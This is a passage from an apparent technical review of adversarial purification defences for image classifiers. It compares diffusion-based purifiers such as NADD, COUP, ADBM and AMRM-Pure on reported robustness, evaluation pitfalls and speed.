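| Diffusion | 74.52 | 38.37 | 1.08 |
| Both | 74.00 | 49.92 | 1.09 |

The combination clearly works better against an oblivious attacker when the diffusion stage adds very little noise, as here. When it adds more noise, an ordinary wavelet denoiser in the first stage did almost as well as ESRGAN (68.63% compared with 68.75%), so the benefit may not depend on super-resolution. Adding super-resolution to a faster diffusion purifier raised accuracy only from 59.37% to 60.76% against PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

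"Shared Vulnerabilities" tested more directly whether purifiers undo small changes. Its researchers randomly raised or lowered every value of an image by 16/255, made five such versions, and compared each purified version with the purified original. They averaged ten runs for every random purifier. Each location in the image then received one of three labels:

- *Purified* meant that the output changed by no more than 2/255 in all five versions.
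- *Smooth* meant that the output always changed by more than this in the same direction, although the input had changed in both directions.
- *Sensitive* covered everything else.

For example, a location would count as purified if its output changes were 1, −1, 0, 2 and −2 brightness steps. It would count as smooth if they were 5, 6, 4, 7 and 5 and the input changes had mixed signs, and as sensitive if they were 6, −5, 7, −6 and 5.

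In the resulting maps, stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive locations, but among the other locations, more were smooth than purified. The researchers therefore conclude that purification rarely undoes a change. This held across simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models, but they did not test any GAN purifiers.

The maps are weaker evidence than they might appear because the finding comes from visual inspection, without percentages, and the changes were random rather than adversarial. The five comparisons at each location also share one baseline. With a random purifier, an error in that baseline would shift all five results in the same direction and could make the location look smooth.

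### Adding more noise without losing the picture

If too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, a designer could add more and find another way to preserve the content. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) do this in *NADD*, which stands for noise-amplified diffusion defence. They want the purified image to lie in a ring around the incoming one, close enough to keep its content but far enough away not to reproduce the perturbation:

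κ_min < distance from the incoming image < κ_max

The purifier picks a random target in this ring. At each denoising step, it combines the diffusion model's proposed step with a step towards the target. The weight on the target shrinks with the noise level and reaches zero before the last steps, because guidance there could rebuild the perturbation. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising.

The proof gives only a very weak guarantee that the image stays out of the middle of the ring. For a process with N steps, the lower bound on the probability is 1/(2√(2π)N), which is less than 1% for 29 steps. The practical case for NADD therefore depends on its test results.

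Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and call it a record, about two points above the previous best. That previous best appears to be the 42.15% Lee and Kim reported for their purifier, which they measured with PGD. The PuriFlow paper had already reported 52.92% under AutoAttack at the same ε with a ResNet-50. The attacks may have used gradients of different quality, so these figures don't establish which purifier is best.

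### The same fixes return

Researchers have tried to improve diffusion purifiers in much the same ways as GAN purifiers. One approach brings the classifier into the process. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, note that denoising moves an image towards more probable pictures, which may lie on the border between two classes. Their purifier, COUP, therefore moves the image in the direction that increases

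log p(x) + λ · log(highest class probability)

The first term steers the output towards plausible pictures, the second towards pictures that the classifier labels confidently, and λ sets the balance. This guidance doesn't need the correct label, so it works at test time, unlike IP-GAN's label term. Like the anti-adversary layer, it favours the class that the classifier currently ranks highest. If denoising hasn't already moved an attacked image back across the decision boundary, the guidance can therefore push it further towards the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same objection to classifier guidance.

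Zhang and colleagues report better robustness than DiffPure's, with 73.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations. But they computed the attack's gradients with the adjoint method, so the true figure is probably lower.

Another fix is to train on attacked images. A standard diffusion model learns only from clean images with added noise, but purification starts from an attacked image with added noise, which still contains √α · δ. ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model, 2024) trains the model to turn the noisy attacked image back into the clean original, so it learns to remove the perturbation along with the noise. This is essentially APE-GAN's paired training applied to a diffusion model.

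*PurSAMERE* lists CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure and a later purifier, apparently ADBM, under a 200-step L∞ attack that combines BPDA with averaging. Accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean images to 42.2% under attack with DiffPure, and from 91.9% to 47.7% with the later purifier. The improvement is useful, but more than half of the attacked images still get the wrong label.

*AMRM-Pure* compares internal representations, but focuses on how parts of one picture relate to each other. It uses a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the rest. Its attention weights set how much each visible patch contributes. Suppose the network is rebuilding a brick with brightness 0.5 from other bricks of the same brightness and a patch of sky at 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the bricks, a simple weighted average would be 0.54. If an attack raises the sky's weight to 60%, the average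 rises to 0.74, although the visible pixels have hardly changed.

AMRM-Pure proves a lower bound on the reconstruction error that rises with the change in attention. It purifies an image by adjusting its pixels to reduce that change. It applies this idea to a masked autoencoder, which is not a diffusion model, and to the diffusion model MaskDiT. Another version fine-tunes the purifier with a classification loss, much as AToP does with a GAN.

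### The cost of many steps

DiffPure takes much longer than a GAN that purifies an image in one pass. On one H100 graphics card, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure's 100 steps. Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the whole process eight times with increasing noise, took 46.98 seconds. NADD took 29 steps and 1.08 seconds, making it about 43 times faster than Lee and Kim's purifier (the abstract gives 47).

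In the PuriFlow test, ESRGAN took 0.01 seconds, and even a light diffusion stage took about 100 times as long. This roughly indicates the speed gap that remains, although the test ran on a different card, an RTX 4090. The comparison covers only speed because ESRGAN was not trained as a purifier.

Most of the difference comes from running a large network repeatedly. OSCP (one-step control purification) and DBLP (diffusion bridge distillation for purification) avoid this through consistency distillation. A student network learns to produce the same final image from any two neighbouring points on the path that a many-step diffusion model would follow. Once its outputs agree along the whole path, it can go from the noisy image to the final one in a single step. OSCP and DBLP include adversarial noise in this training so that the step removes the perturbation as well as the Gaussian noise.

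NADD averages about 0.04 seconds per step, so a one-step purifier with a network of similar size could come close to the speed of a GAN. A single step also makes it practical to compute gradients directly through the whole defence, so tests of one-step purifiers don't need the adjoint method, which made DiffPure look far more robust than it was.
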